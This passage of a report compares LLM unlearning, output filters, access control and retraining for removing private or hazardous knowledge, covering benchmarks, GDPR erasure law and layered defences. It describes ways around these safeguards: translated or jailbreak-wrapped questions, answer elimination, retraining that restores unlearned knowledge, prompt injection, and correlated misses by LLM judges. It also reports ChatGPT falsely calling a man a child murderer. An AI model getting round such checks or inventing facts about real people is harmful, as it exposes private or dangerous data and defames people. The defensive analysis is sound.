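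Pan and Wang's tests of the filter alone measured only how often it refused. On TOFU, with Llama-3-8B, it refused 92.5 to 97.5% of the questions about forgotten authors and 0.6 to 7.5% of those about other authors. A classifier of the kind Thaker and colleagues used refused every question about forgotten authors and up to 9.7% of the others. On WMDP, Pan and Wang's filter refused 93 to 97% of the hazardous questions, and it refused about 3% of MMLU questions. The Llama model in the TOFU test had never learned about the invented authors, so the TOFU figures measure only how well the filter sorts questions, not what a model would have leaked.

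Deng et al. and Turani et al. measured how closely a model resembled one that had never seen the forgotten data. "Forget quality" is the p-value of a statistical test that compares the two models, and a value above 0.05 means the test can't distinguish them. With 1% of TOFU's authors to forget, Deng et al.'s blocking scored 0.165 on Llama-2-7B, while NPO scored 0.003. GUARD-IT scored 0.77 and 0.92 on two small Llama models. With 5% to forget, its scores fell to 0.001 and 0.004, so the test could easily distinguish the models.

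Turani and colleagues compared their method, GUARD-IT, with 16 others. When Llama-3.1-8B had to forget 5% of authors, UNDIAL, a method that changes the model's weights, scored higher than GUARD-IT on a combined measure of forgetting and usefulness (0.64 compared with 0.58), and its answers were about as fluent. However, UNDIAL forgot almost nothing in one of the other settings, whereas GUARD-IT gave similar results in all six Llama settings.

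### Indirect questions and other languages

TOFU's questions are unusually easy to recognise because they contain the author's name, so Kim and colleagues rewrote them without names. For example, "What is the profession of Hsiao Yun-Hwa's father?" became a question about the father of a Taiwanese author known for leadership books.

The unprotected model leaked in only 15.6% of its answers to such questions, often because it wrote about the wrong author. RMU leaked only slightly less, at 14.6%, although it had done very well on the direct questions. ECO, a method that scrambles a question when a classifier flags it, leaked in 13.9%. CURE leaked in 4.8%, probably because it checks the draft, which may contain the forbidden fact even when the question gives no hint of it. NPO leaked least of these, at 3.2%, but caused the damage described above. The prompt raised leakage to 22.4%.

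Rewording and translation are milder challenges. The classifier in GUARD missed up to 2.6% of reworded TOFU questions and up to 4.3% of adversarial ones. Pan and Wang translated the questions about forgotten authors into French and Russian. The classifier modelled on Thaker and colleagues' work had caught every original question, but it caught 49 to 80% in French and 11 to 20% in Russian. Pan and Wang's own filter caught at least 94% in both languages because its text encoder was multilingual. An operator could presumably give the classifier the same encoder, so the result counts more against English-only filters than against classifiers.

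Activation redirection misses some questions even when they aren't translated. Turani and colleagues report that its check detected 86% of the questions about the forgotten material, and 74% when they wrapped the questions in jailbreak prompts. The unmodified model answered the rest.

### Running costs

These methods add some work to each request, unlike a finished change to the weights. The researchers measured that added work in ways that are hard to compare.

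CURE made answers take 1.32 times as long on TOFU, and ECO 1.38 times. CURE would probably add less delay in ordinary use, where few drafts need rewriting. Pan and Wang's filter took 45 milliseconds for a typical MMLU question, which the first check usually cleared, and 116 to 204 milliseconds for a WMDP question, which usually went on to the second check. Applying the rules to every question would have taken 139 milliseconds on MMLU and raised wrongful refusals there from 3.1% to 27.4%. GUARD takes about 0.1 milliseconds to find the matching forbidden answer, or 5.6 with a more accurate search on TOFU's smallest forget set. Generating the answer probably adds more overhead, because the system has to develop several candidate continuations at once.

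GUARD-IT takes 1.3 to 10.6 minutes to prepare on one graphics processor, and then runs a small text encoder on each question. Preparation time matters when deletion requests keep arriving. Turani and colleagues unlearned ten batches of TOFU authors in sequence. Their method's score stayed constant, while half of the 16 runs that changed the model's weights ended with a combined score of zero.

### The same behaviour, different scores

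These studies report different results for the same methods. Kim and colleagues found ECO fairly effective on TOFU, where it cut direct leakage from 98.3% to 12.8%. Turani and colleagues gave it a forgetting score of 0.08 on the same Llama-3.1-8B model, compared with 0.01 for no unlearning. Turani and colleagues used smaller forget sets, but the main reason for the difference is probably that they measured the probability the model assigns to correct answers, while Kim and colleagues judged the answers it wrote. A model can write a different answer and still assign a high probability to the correct one.

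Which measure matters depends on the attacker's access. An attacker who sees only the text of one answer can't use a hidden probability, but one who can request many samples or see token probabilities may be able to.

Forget quality can even penalise good protection. Deng and colleagues included a hypothetical perfect filter that replaces every answer about a forgotten author with "I'm not sure". The filter leaks nothing, yet it scored 0.0002, far worse than NPO. A model that had never seen the authors would invent an answer, so invented answers score better than honest refusals. In one of Kim and colleagues' examples, CURE replaces a father's true profession, civil engineer, with "renowned artist". Such inventions could harm a real person, and most people who ask a company to forget their family would not want it to publish false details instead.

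Multiple-choice scores have a different problem, because they depend on how the researchers count a refusal. Pan and Wang's filter refused 96.0% of the WMDP biology questions on Qwen3-14B, and accuracy was 27.1%. If refusals counted as wrong answers, accuracy should have been about 3%. If each refusal counts as a random guess among four options, the expected figure is

0.960 × 25% + 0.040 × 79.6% = 27.2%

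This is almost exactly what they reported, so they seem to have scored refusals as guesses. Kim and colleagues instead required the model to write one of the options. With RMU, the model wrote a valid option for only 7.5% of the biology questions and got 1.9% right. The usual scoring method gives RMU about 30% because it counts the option with the highest probability under the model as the answer, even if the model would write nonsense.

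CURE scored 0.08% on the same questions while giving a valid option 97.4% of the time. A model with no knowledge of biology would be right a quarter of the time by guessing, so a score this close to zero means CURE is using the correct answer to avoid it. Anyone who knew this could remove the option it chose, ask again with the remaining three, and in principle find the answer by elimination.

Turani and colleagues measured a similar effect when they tested whether an attacker could distinguish forgotten texts from texts the model had never seen. A score of 0.5 again means chance. Their method reduced the scores of four of five attacks from nearly 1.00 to 0.25. But an attacker can reverse the guesses and score 0.75, because the model now does unusually badly on the texts it was meant to forget.

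### What the tests leave out

Some of these systems were built using the test questions. Kim and colleagues put WMDP's questions and answers on CURE's forbidden list because the training texts used in the original WMDP work were not public. Pan and Wang also drew the groups behind their refusal rules from the test questions. This is reasonable for TOFU, where the task is to forget a known list of facts. But WMDP's questions are meant to represent a much larger body of dangerous knowledge, and recognising them doesn't show that a system would recognise the rest.

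Ataee and Triantafillou distinguish "untraining", which removes the influence of particular data, from unlearning, which removes a broader concept or ability. They place TOFU closer to untraining and class WMDP as unlearning. A method's rank on one benchmark is therefore weak evidence of its rank on the other. They also found that methods with similar forgetting scores could change a model's internals in very different ways.

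Most tests also keep questions about forgotten and retained material apart. In 2024, Thaker and colleagues recommended that test data contain real dependencies, so that searching for a name would no longer be enough. *LLM Unlearning Benchmarks Are Weak Measures of Progress*, a later position paper led by Thaker, took the criticism further. Ataee and Triantafillou cite it for the point that forget and retain queries may be statistically dependent. For instance, a user might ask which of two authors was born first when the model is supposed to have forgotten only one of them. Answering may reveal information the model should withhold, but a refusal also withholds information it should still give.

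TOFU requires researchers to teach the model about the invented authors first, and Fan and colleagues found that this step alone substantially reduced a model's ability to follow instructions. A later claim that unlearning preserved usefulness may therefore mean only that unlearning did not reduce it further.

Few of the tests let the attacker change the weights. Fan and colleagues reviewed twelve weight-changing methods, only five of which had been tested against such an attacker in earlier work. This test would be pointless for the four newer methods above because they leave the knowledge in the weights, as Turani and colleagues and Pan and Wang acknowledge about their own methods. A ranking that puts these four methods above RMU is therefore valid only for models that stay on the developer's servers.

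Even among weight-changing methods, the ranking depends on the attack. Fan and colleagues found that methods such as NPO generally resist retraining on the forgotten subject better, while methods such as RMU resist training on unrelated tasks better. The second finding is hard to reconcile with Łucki and colleagues' experiment, in which training on ten unrelated examples restored more knowledge after RMU than after NPO. The choice of examples and training settings may matter as much as the method.

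Finally, none of the five comparisons includes document permissions. TOFU and WMDP test what a model knows without distinguishing between users, so they can't measure access control. A fairer test for an office assistant would put some facts in the model's weights and others in documents, give users different permissions, and count both leaks and wrongly withheld answers.

### The results side by side

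Each cell in the table gives the forgetting score, then the score for what the model should keep. Scores are comparable only within a row, subject to the reservations in the last column, because the models and scoring rules differ between rows even where the unit is the same. The exception is the two rows from Kim and colleagues, which differ only in the questions used.

| Study and test | Scores | No protection | Prompt | Filter | NPO | RMU | New method | Comparable along the row? |
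|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thaker and colleagues, WMDP biology | Accuracy (lower is better); MMLU | 63.7%; 58.1% | 48.7%; 46.1% | 47.5%; 56.6% | – | 31.2%; 57.1% | – | Partly: RMU's figures come from another paper |
| Pan and Wang, WMDP biology, Qwen3-14B | Accuracy (lower is better); MMLU | 79.6%; 74.7% | – | 27.1%; 73.1% (refusal rules) | 26.3%; 25.1% | 46.1%; 59.9% | 28.9%; 73.3% (rules in the prompt) | Partly: refusals seem to count as guesses |
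| Kim and colleagues, TOFU 10%, Llama-3.1-8B, direct questions | Leakage (lower is better); match on other authors | 98.3%; 0.995 | 58.5%; 0.865 | – | 8.5%; 0.486 | 4.0%; 0.991 | 2.3%; 0.995 | Yes |
| The same, indirect questions | Leakage only | 15.6% | 22.4% | – | 3.2% | 14.6% | 4.8% | Yes |
| Deng and colleagues, TOFU 1%, Llama-2-7B | Forget quality (higher is better); usefulness | 0.000004; 0.624 | 0.0005; 0.624 | 0.0002; 0.624 | 0.003; 0.599 | – | 0.165; 0.624 | Partly: the filter is an imaginary perfect one |
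| Turani and colleagues, TOFU 5%, Llama-3.2-1B | Forgetting (higher is better); usefulness | 0.09; 0.60 | 0.14; 0.60 (flagged questions only) | – | 0.52; 0.45 | 0.29; 0.55 | 0.63; 0.60 | Yes, but refusals score badly by design |

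## Which of these methods counts as deletion in law?

A person who finds her phone number in a chatbot's answers can ask the company to delete it. Filtering, unlearning and retraining might all stop the number from appearing, but they may not all meet the company's legal duty. This dispute has gone furthest in the European Union, where the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people rights over information that relates to them.

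### The rights to erasure and correction

Article 17 of the GDPR, often called the right to be forgotten, obliges a company to erase someone's personal data without undue delay on any of several grounds. For example, the person may have withdrawn the consent the company relied on, or the company may have used the data unlawfully. The person can also object to the use of their data, and the company must then erase it unless it has an overriding reason to continue. There are exceptions, including for freedom of expression and some research. Article 16 gives people the right to have inaccurate data corrected. The company must also be able to demonstrate that it complied, so it needs evidence that it deleted the data.

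Neither article mentions trained models. Machine-learning researchers often read Article 17 as covering the model as well as the training data, but Bogen and colleagues note that this is still disputed. The answer depends largely on whether the weights contain personal data. If they do, a person can ask the company to erase that data from them; otherwise, the person's rights extend only to the training records, the stored conversations and the model's answers.

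### Do the weights contain personal data?

*Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024), a paper by Hamburg's data protection authority (HmbBfDI), says that language models do not store personal data. It points out that a model splits text into tokens. The name Mia Müller becomes the fragments "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller", and the model learns only how likely one fragment is to follow another. On this view, neither the fragments nor the relationships between them refer to a particular person in the way that a vehicle's identification number refers to its owner.

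HmbBfDI accepts that researchers have extracted personal details from models. But under EU case law, ways of identifying people don't count if they are illegal or take disproportionate effort, and HmbBfDI argues that extraction attacks may be both. It concludes that people can demand access, correction and erasure for a chatbot's inputs and outputs, but not for the model itself. Training must still comply with the GDPR, but other companies may use a model even if its developer broke the law in training it.

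The argument from fragments would also imply that a text file contains no names, since the file stores each name as a series of numbers that mean nothing individually. The relevant question is whether someone can get the name back out. HmbBfDI's better argument is that a model, unlike an encrypted file, has no key that restores all its training data. But a person who wants her phone number erased is not worried about the rest of the data, and researchers have extracted a whole Harry Potter novel from an open-weight model. Extraction may also take less effort than HmbBfDI suggests. The regulator cites an attack whose queries cost only $200, though it objects that this excludes the expertise and the work of checking the results against nine terabytes of text.

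The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, took a different view five months later. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) holds that personal data may remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters. Regulators should therefore decide case by case whether a model is anonymous, in which case the GDPR does not apply to it. For everyone whose data went into the training, there must be no more than an insignificant likelihood that somebody could

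- extract her personal data directly from the model, or
- obtain it through queries, whether deliberately or by accident.

To decide whether a model is anonymous, regulators have to consider every means of identifying people that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. They have to take into account the cost and time required, the available technology, and the possibility that the model reaches people the developer never intended to have it. They should also consider direct access to the model, so an output filter alone can't make a model anonymous.

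The opinion mentions unlearning and output filters only as measures that can help a company argue that its interest in using the data outweighs people's rights. It also warns against confusing such measures with what the GDPR already requires. It therefore doesn't establish that either one satisfies a request under Article 17.

If a developer used personal data unlawfully, a regulator can order it to erase part of the dataset. If that is impossible, the regulator can order it to erase the whole dataset or even the model, provided this is proportionate. But if the developer can show that it has since made the model anonymous, the earlier violation should not affect the model's use. An unlearning method that provably removed personal data would therefore be very valuable to developers.

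In a copyright case, GEMA v OpenAI, a Munich regional court has since rejected reasoning like Hamburg's. It held in November 2025 that song lyrics which a model had memorised were present in the model's weights, and that this amounted to copying them. The ruling was open to appeal, and copyright law doesn't determine what counts as personal data. But the ruling weakens the claim that a text is no longer stored once training has turned it into probabilities.

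### One annulled fine and an unfinished reform

GDPR enforcement has done little to settle which methods count as deletion. Italy's regulator fined OpenAI €15 million in November 2024 for several violations connected with ChatGPT, but the Court of Rome annulled the decision on 18 March 2026. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) describes the regulator's decision as the only final enforcement action of its kind in Europe.

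The EU is also revising the GDPR. The member states agreed on their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). A new Article 88bis would let companies use personal data to develop and run AI without consent, on the basis of a "legitimate interest", according to KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026). noyb's *AI* (2026) calls this "digital expropriation" and says that the safeguards in the text, such as the right to object, already apply. The member states would keep the existing definition of personal data, White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*.

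If this text became law, people would find it harder to argue that a company had trained on their data unlawfully, which is one of the grounds for erasure. They could still object to the use of their data, and regulators would still have to decide whether a model's weights contain that data. The European Parliament expects to settle its position on the text in February 2027 and must then negotiate with the member states before it can become law.

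### What OpenAI offered when people complained

In April 2024, noyb, a privacy organisation in Vienna, filed the first of two complaints involving these rights. It concerned a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT got wrong. noyb asked OpenAI to correct or erase the date. According to noyb's *2025 Annual Report* (2026), OpenAI replied that it couldn't correct the data and could only block it on certain prompts, which would leave the false date in the system.

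noyb filed the second complaint in March 2025 for Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian who is not a public figure. When he asked ChatGPT who he was, it answered that he had murdered two of his sons, had tried to murder the third, and had received a 21-year prison sentence. The story was false, but it included his real home town and the correct number of sons. noyb's *Complaint* (2025) asks Norway's regulator to order OpenAI to delete the output and fine-tune the model so that it gives accurate results about him. It also asks for a temporary restriction on the use of his data, and suggests a fine.

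ChatGPT no longer repeats the story. heise online's *ChatGPT turns man into murderer* reports that noyb attributes this to the chatbot's internet access. If so, the improvement comes from search results in the context, and the model might still invent a crime when it answers without searching.

Erasure is a poor remedy for Holmen's problem. Probably no training document accused him of murder, so OpenAI could delete every document about him, retrain the model, and still get a false story. Fine-tuning is a more practical request, but it would probably only suppress the story.

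OpenAI described its options in more detail in a separate case, which began when a Dutch complainant asked what data the company held about them. The Irish Data Protection Commission's *Record of Amicable Resolution* (2025) summarises its replies. OpenAI said that its training data has no index by person. It said it could search for a specific identifier, such as a verified email address, but that this would not find everything about the complainant. It found no instance of the complainant's address. It also promised to filter the complainant's verified data out of future training runs and not to train on content from their account. The regulator closed the case after the complainant didn't respond to a final letter.

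This offer applies only to future models. It also covers only data that OpenAI can recognise as the complainant's, so a forum post that mentions them by first name and workplace would probably stay in the data.

Both of noyb's complaints went to the Irish regulator because OpenAI has its European base in Dublin. noyb had argued against this in Holmen's case, saying that the Dublin office mainly handles sales and that OpenAI makes decisions about the model in the United States. The last entry in *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, noyb's log of the first case, is from January 2025, when the Irish regulator passed the complaint to a complaint-handling unit. noyb still listed the second complaint as pending in August 2026, 17 months after filing it.

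### Five mismatches

Even if the law required companies to erase data from weights, unlearning might not achieve what the person wanted. Bogen and colleagues describe five mismatches between the aims of unlearning and what its methods can do.

1. **Suppressing an output doesn't remove the training data.** If a law explicitly requires removal, suppression would probably not be enough.
2. **Removing the training data doesn't reliably suppress the output.** A developer can remove every record of a phone number and retrain, and the new model may still produce that number from what it learned about other numbers.
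3. **A model is not the same as its outputs.** Researchers usually test unlearning by asking questions, but an answer also depends on what the user puts in the prompt. This is why a retrained model could still guess a woman's health from her address and demographic details.
4. **A model is not the same as what people do with its outputs.** Someone can put a harmless-looking answer to harmful use, and no change to the model can anticipate every use.
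5. **Unlearning can have unintended effects.** Removing or suppressing one thing may change answers about others, in ways that are hard to predict.

The phone number in the second mismatch can be much easier to guess if a model has learned her colleagues' numbers. A random guess at a seven-digit number has a one in ten million chance of being right. But if everyone at her company has a number with the same first four digits, followed by a three-digit extension, the model has only 1,000 possibilities left for hers. If the company assigns extensions by department, there may be a few dozen.

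Bogen and colleagues give a similar example from image generation. The developers of CommonCanvas trained it only on images with Creative Commons licences, which permit reuse. The model can still draw a recognisable Mickey Mouse because some of those images were personal photographs that included the character.

The right remedy depends on the complaint. If a person objects that a company trained a model on her data without permission, retraining without the data resolves her objection, even if the model can still guess something about her. If she objects that strangers can get her phone number from the model, retraining may not help, but a filter might.

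The fifth mismatch can create a separate legal problem. Methods such as CURE can replace a true fact with an invented one. If a company did this in response to a person's erasure request, it would be publishing inaccurate personal data, which the GDPR also forbids.

### Do companies need unlearning to comply?

The case for unlearning is that companies need something cheaper and faster than the alternatives if the right to erasure covers a model's weights. Destroying a model because one person wants her data erased would be disproportionate when the model also learned from data about millions of others. Retraining it for each request would be too expensive and too slow. California's privacy law, for instance, gives businesses 45 days to respond to a deletion request, which they can extend to 90.

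This is a good reason to want unlearning that works, but it does not make suppression count as erasure. The methods that guarantee removal generally have to be part of the original training, so a developer can't apply them to a finished model. Bogen and colleagues also mention the option of collecting requests and handling many of them in one retraining run. Developers train new models regularly anyway, and OpenAI's promise to the Dutch complainant works in much the same way. But the old model stays in use until the new one is ready, and people who have downloaded an open-weight model can keep it indefinitely.

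A better argument for unlearning is that European courts have accepted suppression before. In 2019 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that Google had to hide certain search results about a person from users in the EU, but did not necessarily have to delete the information from its underlying storage. Bogen and colleagues see output suppression as the closest equivalent for language models. They expect regulators to ask whether a company made a reasonable effort, and to judge this by how hard the information still is to extract.

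The comparison with Google is imperfect because a search engine links to pages other people published, whereas a model developer collected the training data itself. The argument also supports filters as much as unlearning, since Kim and colleagues' system for checking answers did at least as well on direct questions as the unlearning methods RMU and NPO. A company that only has to keep information out of a chatbot's answers may therefore not need unlearning.

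Unlearning has a clearer advantage over filters when the weights leave the company's servers. But the evidence for unlearning is also weakest in that case, since further training brought back most of the unlearned knowledge in Deeb and Roger's main tests. A company would find it hard to argue on that evidence that the likelihood of extraction was insignificant. For now, it can reasonably describe unlearning as an effort to reduce disclosure, but it should not tell the person that it has erased her data from the model.

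### What a company can show a regulator

The methods produce very different evidence of deletion.

| Method | What the company can show | What remains unproved |
|---|---|---|
| Access control, with the data in a separate store | The deleted source record, and logs of who opened it | That no copy survives in saved answers, or in the weights of a model trained on the record |
| Prompt or output filter | Test questions that the system now blocks | That other wordings don't get through; the data may still be in the weights |
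| Unlearning | A changed model, and attempts at extraction that failed | That the information is gone from the weights |
| Retraining without the data | The new dataset, and a record of the training run that used it | That the search found every copy, and that the model can't produce the information anyway |

Access control does not delete anything by itself, since a file still exists after an employee loses permission to open it. But it lets the company keep the data in a store where it can find and delete it. A thorough deletion also covers the chunks and vectors in the search index, the backups, and any stored conversations that quote the file. The GDPR generally requires a company that erases data to tell the recipients to whom it disclosed the data, and the access logs can help identify them.

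A company that uses a filter may have to keep the phone number someone asked it to delete, because the filter's block list may have to include it. The filter still directly addresses a complaint about outputs, and it would probably satisfy a regulator who shared Hamburg's view. A regulator who applied the EDPB's test would also consider what someone with direct access to the model could extract.

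Failed attempts to extract unlearned information are worth showing to a regulator, especially if outsiders made them and were allowed to retrain the model. Under the EDPB's opinion, regulators should look at documentation of a model's resistance to attacks. But a stronger attack might still succeed.

Retraining provides the strongest evidence of deletion, but a regulator can't find that evidence by examining the weights. Two training runs on the same data produce different weights, so the regulator has no correct set to compare them with. The company has to prove deletion through records of the training process. For example, it could record a hash of the new dataset and keep logs that show which dataset the run used. The regulator could then search that dataset for the person's details, but would face the same difficulty that OpenAI described, because a search for an email address misses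 every document that refers to the person only in other ways.

The separate adapters of Jayaraman and colleagues could provide similar evidence with much less retraining. If only one adapter learned from her records and the original model never saw them, the company can delete that adapter and train a new one on the remaining records. This works only if the company separated the records before training, which is difficult for a developer that collected its data from the open web because it usually can't tell whose records it has.

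## What happens when the methods are combined?

Every method leaves something exposed, so developers usually combine several, a practice security engineers call defence in depth. They hope that a request that gets past one layer will be stopped by the next. How often this happens depends on whether the layers miss the same requests.

### What a second layer adds

Suppose a filter misses 5% of an attacker's requests, and the model behind it, after unlearning, would still answer 40% of all the attacker's requests if there were no filter. If the two failures are independent, 0.05 × 0.40, or 2%, of the requests succeed. But if the model answers every request the filter misses, 5% succeed, and unlearning provides no protection beyond the filter's.

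Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the formula for the cases in between. If two layers see the same requests and miss shares *p*₁ and *p*₂ of them, the share that both miss is

*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

where ρ is the correlation between their failures. In the example, a correlation of 0.1 raises the success rate from 2% to about 3.1%, and a correlation of 0.28 raises it to the full 5%. A fairly weak correlation can therefore mean complete overlap when one layer fails much more often than the other. Still, the second layer helps as long as it stops anything that the first lets through.

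Over 50 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 64% at the 2% rate and 92% at the 5% rate.

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured how often different checks on AI agents miss the same harmful actions, such as deleting a database. The test included 560 actions that the checks should have blocked. A set of fixed text-matching rules missed 13.4% of them, and a language model acting as a judge missed 10.5%. Both methods missed the same action in 1.3% of cases, close to the 1.4% expected if their errors were independent. Two language model judges that each missed 10.5% both missed the same action in 5.2% of cases, compared with an expected 1.1%. Pairing judges from different companies had no clear advantage over pairing judges from the same company.

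Improving one layer doesn't always improve the combination, either. When Yang added rules that cut the rule set's own misses by a fifth, the new rules caught nothing that the judges together had let through. Nobody in this test adapted their requests to the checks, so the results don't show how well any pair would withstand a real attacker.

*SAGE* (2026) points out that layers can fail together because they share training data, an underlying model or a written policy. If 1% of requests cause such a shared failure, perhaps because they are in a language that none of the layers handles well, adding more layers with the same weakness cannot guarantee a joint miss rate below 1%. *CivicShield* (2026), a design for government chatbots, similarly warns about layers that all try to judge what a message means.

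Some leaks get past almost every layer. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* illustrates this with assumed detection rates. If the model refuses 60% of direct prompt injections, an input filter catches 70% and an output filter catches 50%, then 6% of the injections succeed (0.4 × 0.3 × 0.5). But attempts to retrieve a document without permission get past all three every time, because a question about claim 4472 looks just like a question about claim 4471. Only document permissions stop them. The two filters also block 4.9% of legitimate requests in this example, so adding layers can block legitimate requests without preventing more leaks.

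### Removed knowledge can return through the context

Unlearning changes only the weights, so the knowledge it removes can come back through the context. *UnUnlearning* (Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a developer who wants a model to know nothing about tigers. The developer can remove the idea that a tiger is a big, striped cat, but the model still needs "big" and "striped" to describe zebras. A user can then define a tiger in the prompt, and the model can reason about tigers again.

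This would work even if the developer retrained the model without any texts about tigers. Shumailov and colleagues conclude that developers who use unlearning to prevent help with weapons also need to filter what enters the context. Their paper contains no experiments, and it doesn't cover unlearning for privacy, where the problem is somewhat different. A user who types someone's phone number into a prompt already has the number, so it leaks only if the system fetches it for someone who doesn't have it.

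O'Brien and colleagues tested how providing information in the context affected their models trained on data with hazardous biology filtered out. They used another model to write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of biology papers, and asked each question with and without the abstract. With the abstract in the context, the filtered models performed well, as did the unfiltered one.

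They add that people who can find such a text can also read it themselves, so the model may give them little extra help. This applies to an abstract that states the answer, but less to a technical paper that a beginner can't follow. Bogen and colleagues describe a user who already has a recipe for a toxic molecule and only needs the model to explain the difficult steps.

Circuit breaking, a form of unlearning, can block some of this help. It trains the model so that hazardous text produces activations unrelated to the original ones, while the activations for harmless text stay much the same. O'Brien and colleagues found that models with circuit breaking failed to answer the biology questions even when the context contained the answer. Circuit breaking wears off quickly under further training but training-data filtering doesn't, so each method makes up for a weakness in the other. However,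 no combination withstood an attacker who both trained the model further and supplied the text.

### Unlearning can block permitted documents

A model should be able to use a text in its context if the user is allowed to read that text. *Forget to Know, Remember to Use* (2025) reports that after unlearning with RMU, models scored below 0.05 out of 1 on questions about the forgotten facts, even when the context contained those facts. A modified training method raised the scores to 0.99 for Gemma-2B-IT and 0.97 for Qwen3-8B. Across the three unlearning methods in the study, the modification changed how well the models forgot by only two or three percentage points on average.

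If a company unlearns a customer's details, for example, its assistant might be unable to summarise the customer's file for the staff who handle it. An unlearning method modified to let the assistant use details in its context would fix this, but the assistant would also use any file that reached it by mistake, so document permissions would have to keep those files out. The developer of an open-weight model can't control what users put in the context, so it would probably prefer a method that stops the model from using hazardous biology information even when it appears there.

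### Copies between the layers

Some systems save money by caching answers and reusing them when another user asks nearly the same question. This can defeat access control, because the second user may not have permission to open the documents used to write the first user's answer. The cache can also keep an answer after the operator has deleted its source. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends keeping a separate cache for each group of users with the same access, storing no personal data in any of them, and clearing an answer whenever a document it cites changes.

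Xu and colleagues warn that after a model unlearns information, copies may remain in search indexes, caches and the stored state of agents. They recommend testing the whole system, with retrieval on and off and with the caches still full, because a test of the model alone would miss these copies.

### A company assistant over personnel files

The main threats are the curious insider and the attacker who uses prompt injection to exploit an employee's access. Document permissions are the main defense against the insider. The company should first decide whether a general assistant needs personnel records. The insurer in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* leaves them out of its index because Indian law limits the use of personal data to the purpose for which a company collected it. Another company could give its personnel department a separate assistant.

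Permissions don't stop prompt injection, as the attacks on Copilot showed. One defence, which Willison proposed in 2023, divides the work between two models. The first receives the user's request and can use tools, but never reads outside text. The second reads incoming emails and documents, has no permissions, and returns only a structured summary. An instruction hidden in an email can affect only the second model, which can't open any files. This design requires an extra model call, and the company has to restrict what the summary can contain, or the instruction might reach the first model through it.

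An output filter is a useful backup when someone saves bank details in the wrong folder. As long as nobody trains the model on the files, unlearning is unnecessary and stolen weights would contain no personnel data.

The main drawback is the staff time needed to correct old permissions. Files with uncorrected permissions remain exposed, as does anything employees can work out from documents they are allowed to read, such as a colleague's salary.

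### A person who asks a public chatbot to forget her

Suppose a woman finds her home address in a chatbot's answers. The company has to keep the address from ordinary users who ask about her, and perhaps from a stalker who will try many wordings. An output filter provides most of the immediate protection, because the company can add her details to the filter without changing the model.

Removing her data from the weights takes longer. The company can leave her records out of the next training run, but it must first decide which records count as hers. Bogen and colleagues ask whether a request to delete someone's images should also cover family photographs, or pictures with the person in the background.

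A company that had planned for deletion requests could have divided its training data into parts, trained a separate model on each and combined the results. A request would then require retraining only the models trained on that person's records. This sped up deletion for image classifiers and models trained on tables, but Lizzo and Heck consider it rarely practical for large language models because it requires a special training process and far more storage.

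If the chatbot can search the web, it may find her address again on somebody else's page, so the filter has to check answers based on search results too.

The company may have to keep her address to block it, and the filter may still miss some wordings. The old weights still contain her data. If the company has published those weights, she has no protection from people who downloaded them.

Unlearning could reduce the chance of a leak while she waits for the new model. It would be most useful where the filter fails, but each new request means changing the weights again, and repeated changes can damage the model.

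### Hazardous biology in a hosted model

The company's main concern is a determined attacker, but it also has to consider theft of the model's weights. Filters that read both the user's messages and the model's replies provide most of the protection against the attacker, and they can catch hazardous text that the user supplies. Trusted access lets the company relax these filters for vetted biologists.

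Leaving the most hazardous documents out of training is a promising second layer alongside a filter, because the two fail for different reasons. A disguised request that gets past the filter still can't draw out knowledge the model never learned. Anyone who steals the model also gets a less dangerous one. Unlearning would take fewer resources but gives less protection against theft, because a thief could reverse it with further training.

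The filter and the training data could still share a weakness. If the company uses one list of hazardous subjects for both, any subject missing from the list will be in the training data and will also get past the filter. Two groups of experts working separately might miss fewer of the same subjects. The company could measure the remaining overlap by sending the same requests to the model with and without the filter, much as Yang did with checks on agents.

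Legitimate biologists bear most of the burden, as they did when Fable 5's first filters sent nearly all biology questions to a weaker model. If the knowledge is also missing from the weights, vetted users could get it from the restricted database that O'Brien and colleagues suggest. It then helps that a filtered model can use documents in its context, and the company can protect the database with the same kind of permissions as a personnel file.

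Attackers can still spread harmless-looking questions across several accounts, or pass the vetting with a false identity. They can also supply documents that the filter doesn't recognise as hazardous.

### The same knowledge in an open-weight release

Once the developer publishes a model's weights, a determined attacker can download them, and the developer's login rules and filters no longer help. Companies that build products on the model can add their own filters, as Bogen and colleagues note, but those filters protect only the products.

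Training-data filtering has to provide most of the protection. Adding circuit breaking makes it harder to get the model's help with hazardous documents, at least for people who don't train the model further. In O'Brien and colleagues' experiments, the combination also resisted two other attacks better than either method alone, one that put worked examples in the prompt and one that altered the model's activations.

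The developer has to train the model from scratch, and every user, including vaccine researchers, gets a model that knows less biology. Someone with good data and enough skill can still retrain the model and give it the missing documents.

A company that hosts its model can repair a filter after an attack, but an open-weight developer can't recall the copies people have downloaded. The developer therefore needs to test, before release, what people can get from the model when they both retrain it and give it documents. If the model could still provide serious help with a weapon, none of these methods would make it safe to publish, and the developer would do better to host it.

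### What official guidance recommends

The non-profit Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) lists the ten main security risks in applications that use language models. Sensitive information disclosure is second on the 2025 list. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* matches this risk with several controls: cleaning the training data, limiting how much a model can learn from any one record, filtering personal data from answers, testing for memorisation, and setting rules for what the system remembers. It lists document permissions as the first control for OWASP's separate entry on weaknesses in vector search.

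This advice suits the company assistant well. It does not include unlearning, which the book calls "a research result, not a deployed control". The book recommends not fine-tuning models on personal data by default, so there is nothing to unlearn.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) covers data privacy in its voluntary profile for generative AI, published in July 2024. NIST's 2025 taxonomy of attacks on machine learning discusses unlearning as a way to respond when people ask to have their data removed. It notes that exact unlearning methods protect privacy better but require more computing.

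The UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned in December 2025 that developers may never be able to prevent prompt injection completely. It advised them to use ordinary software controls outside the model to limit the damage from a successful attack. This supports making access decisions outside the model, but the warning doesn't address unlearning.

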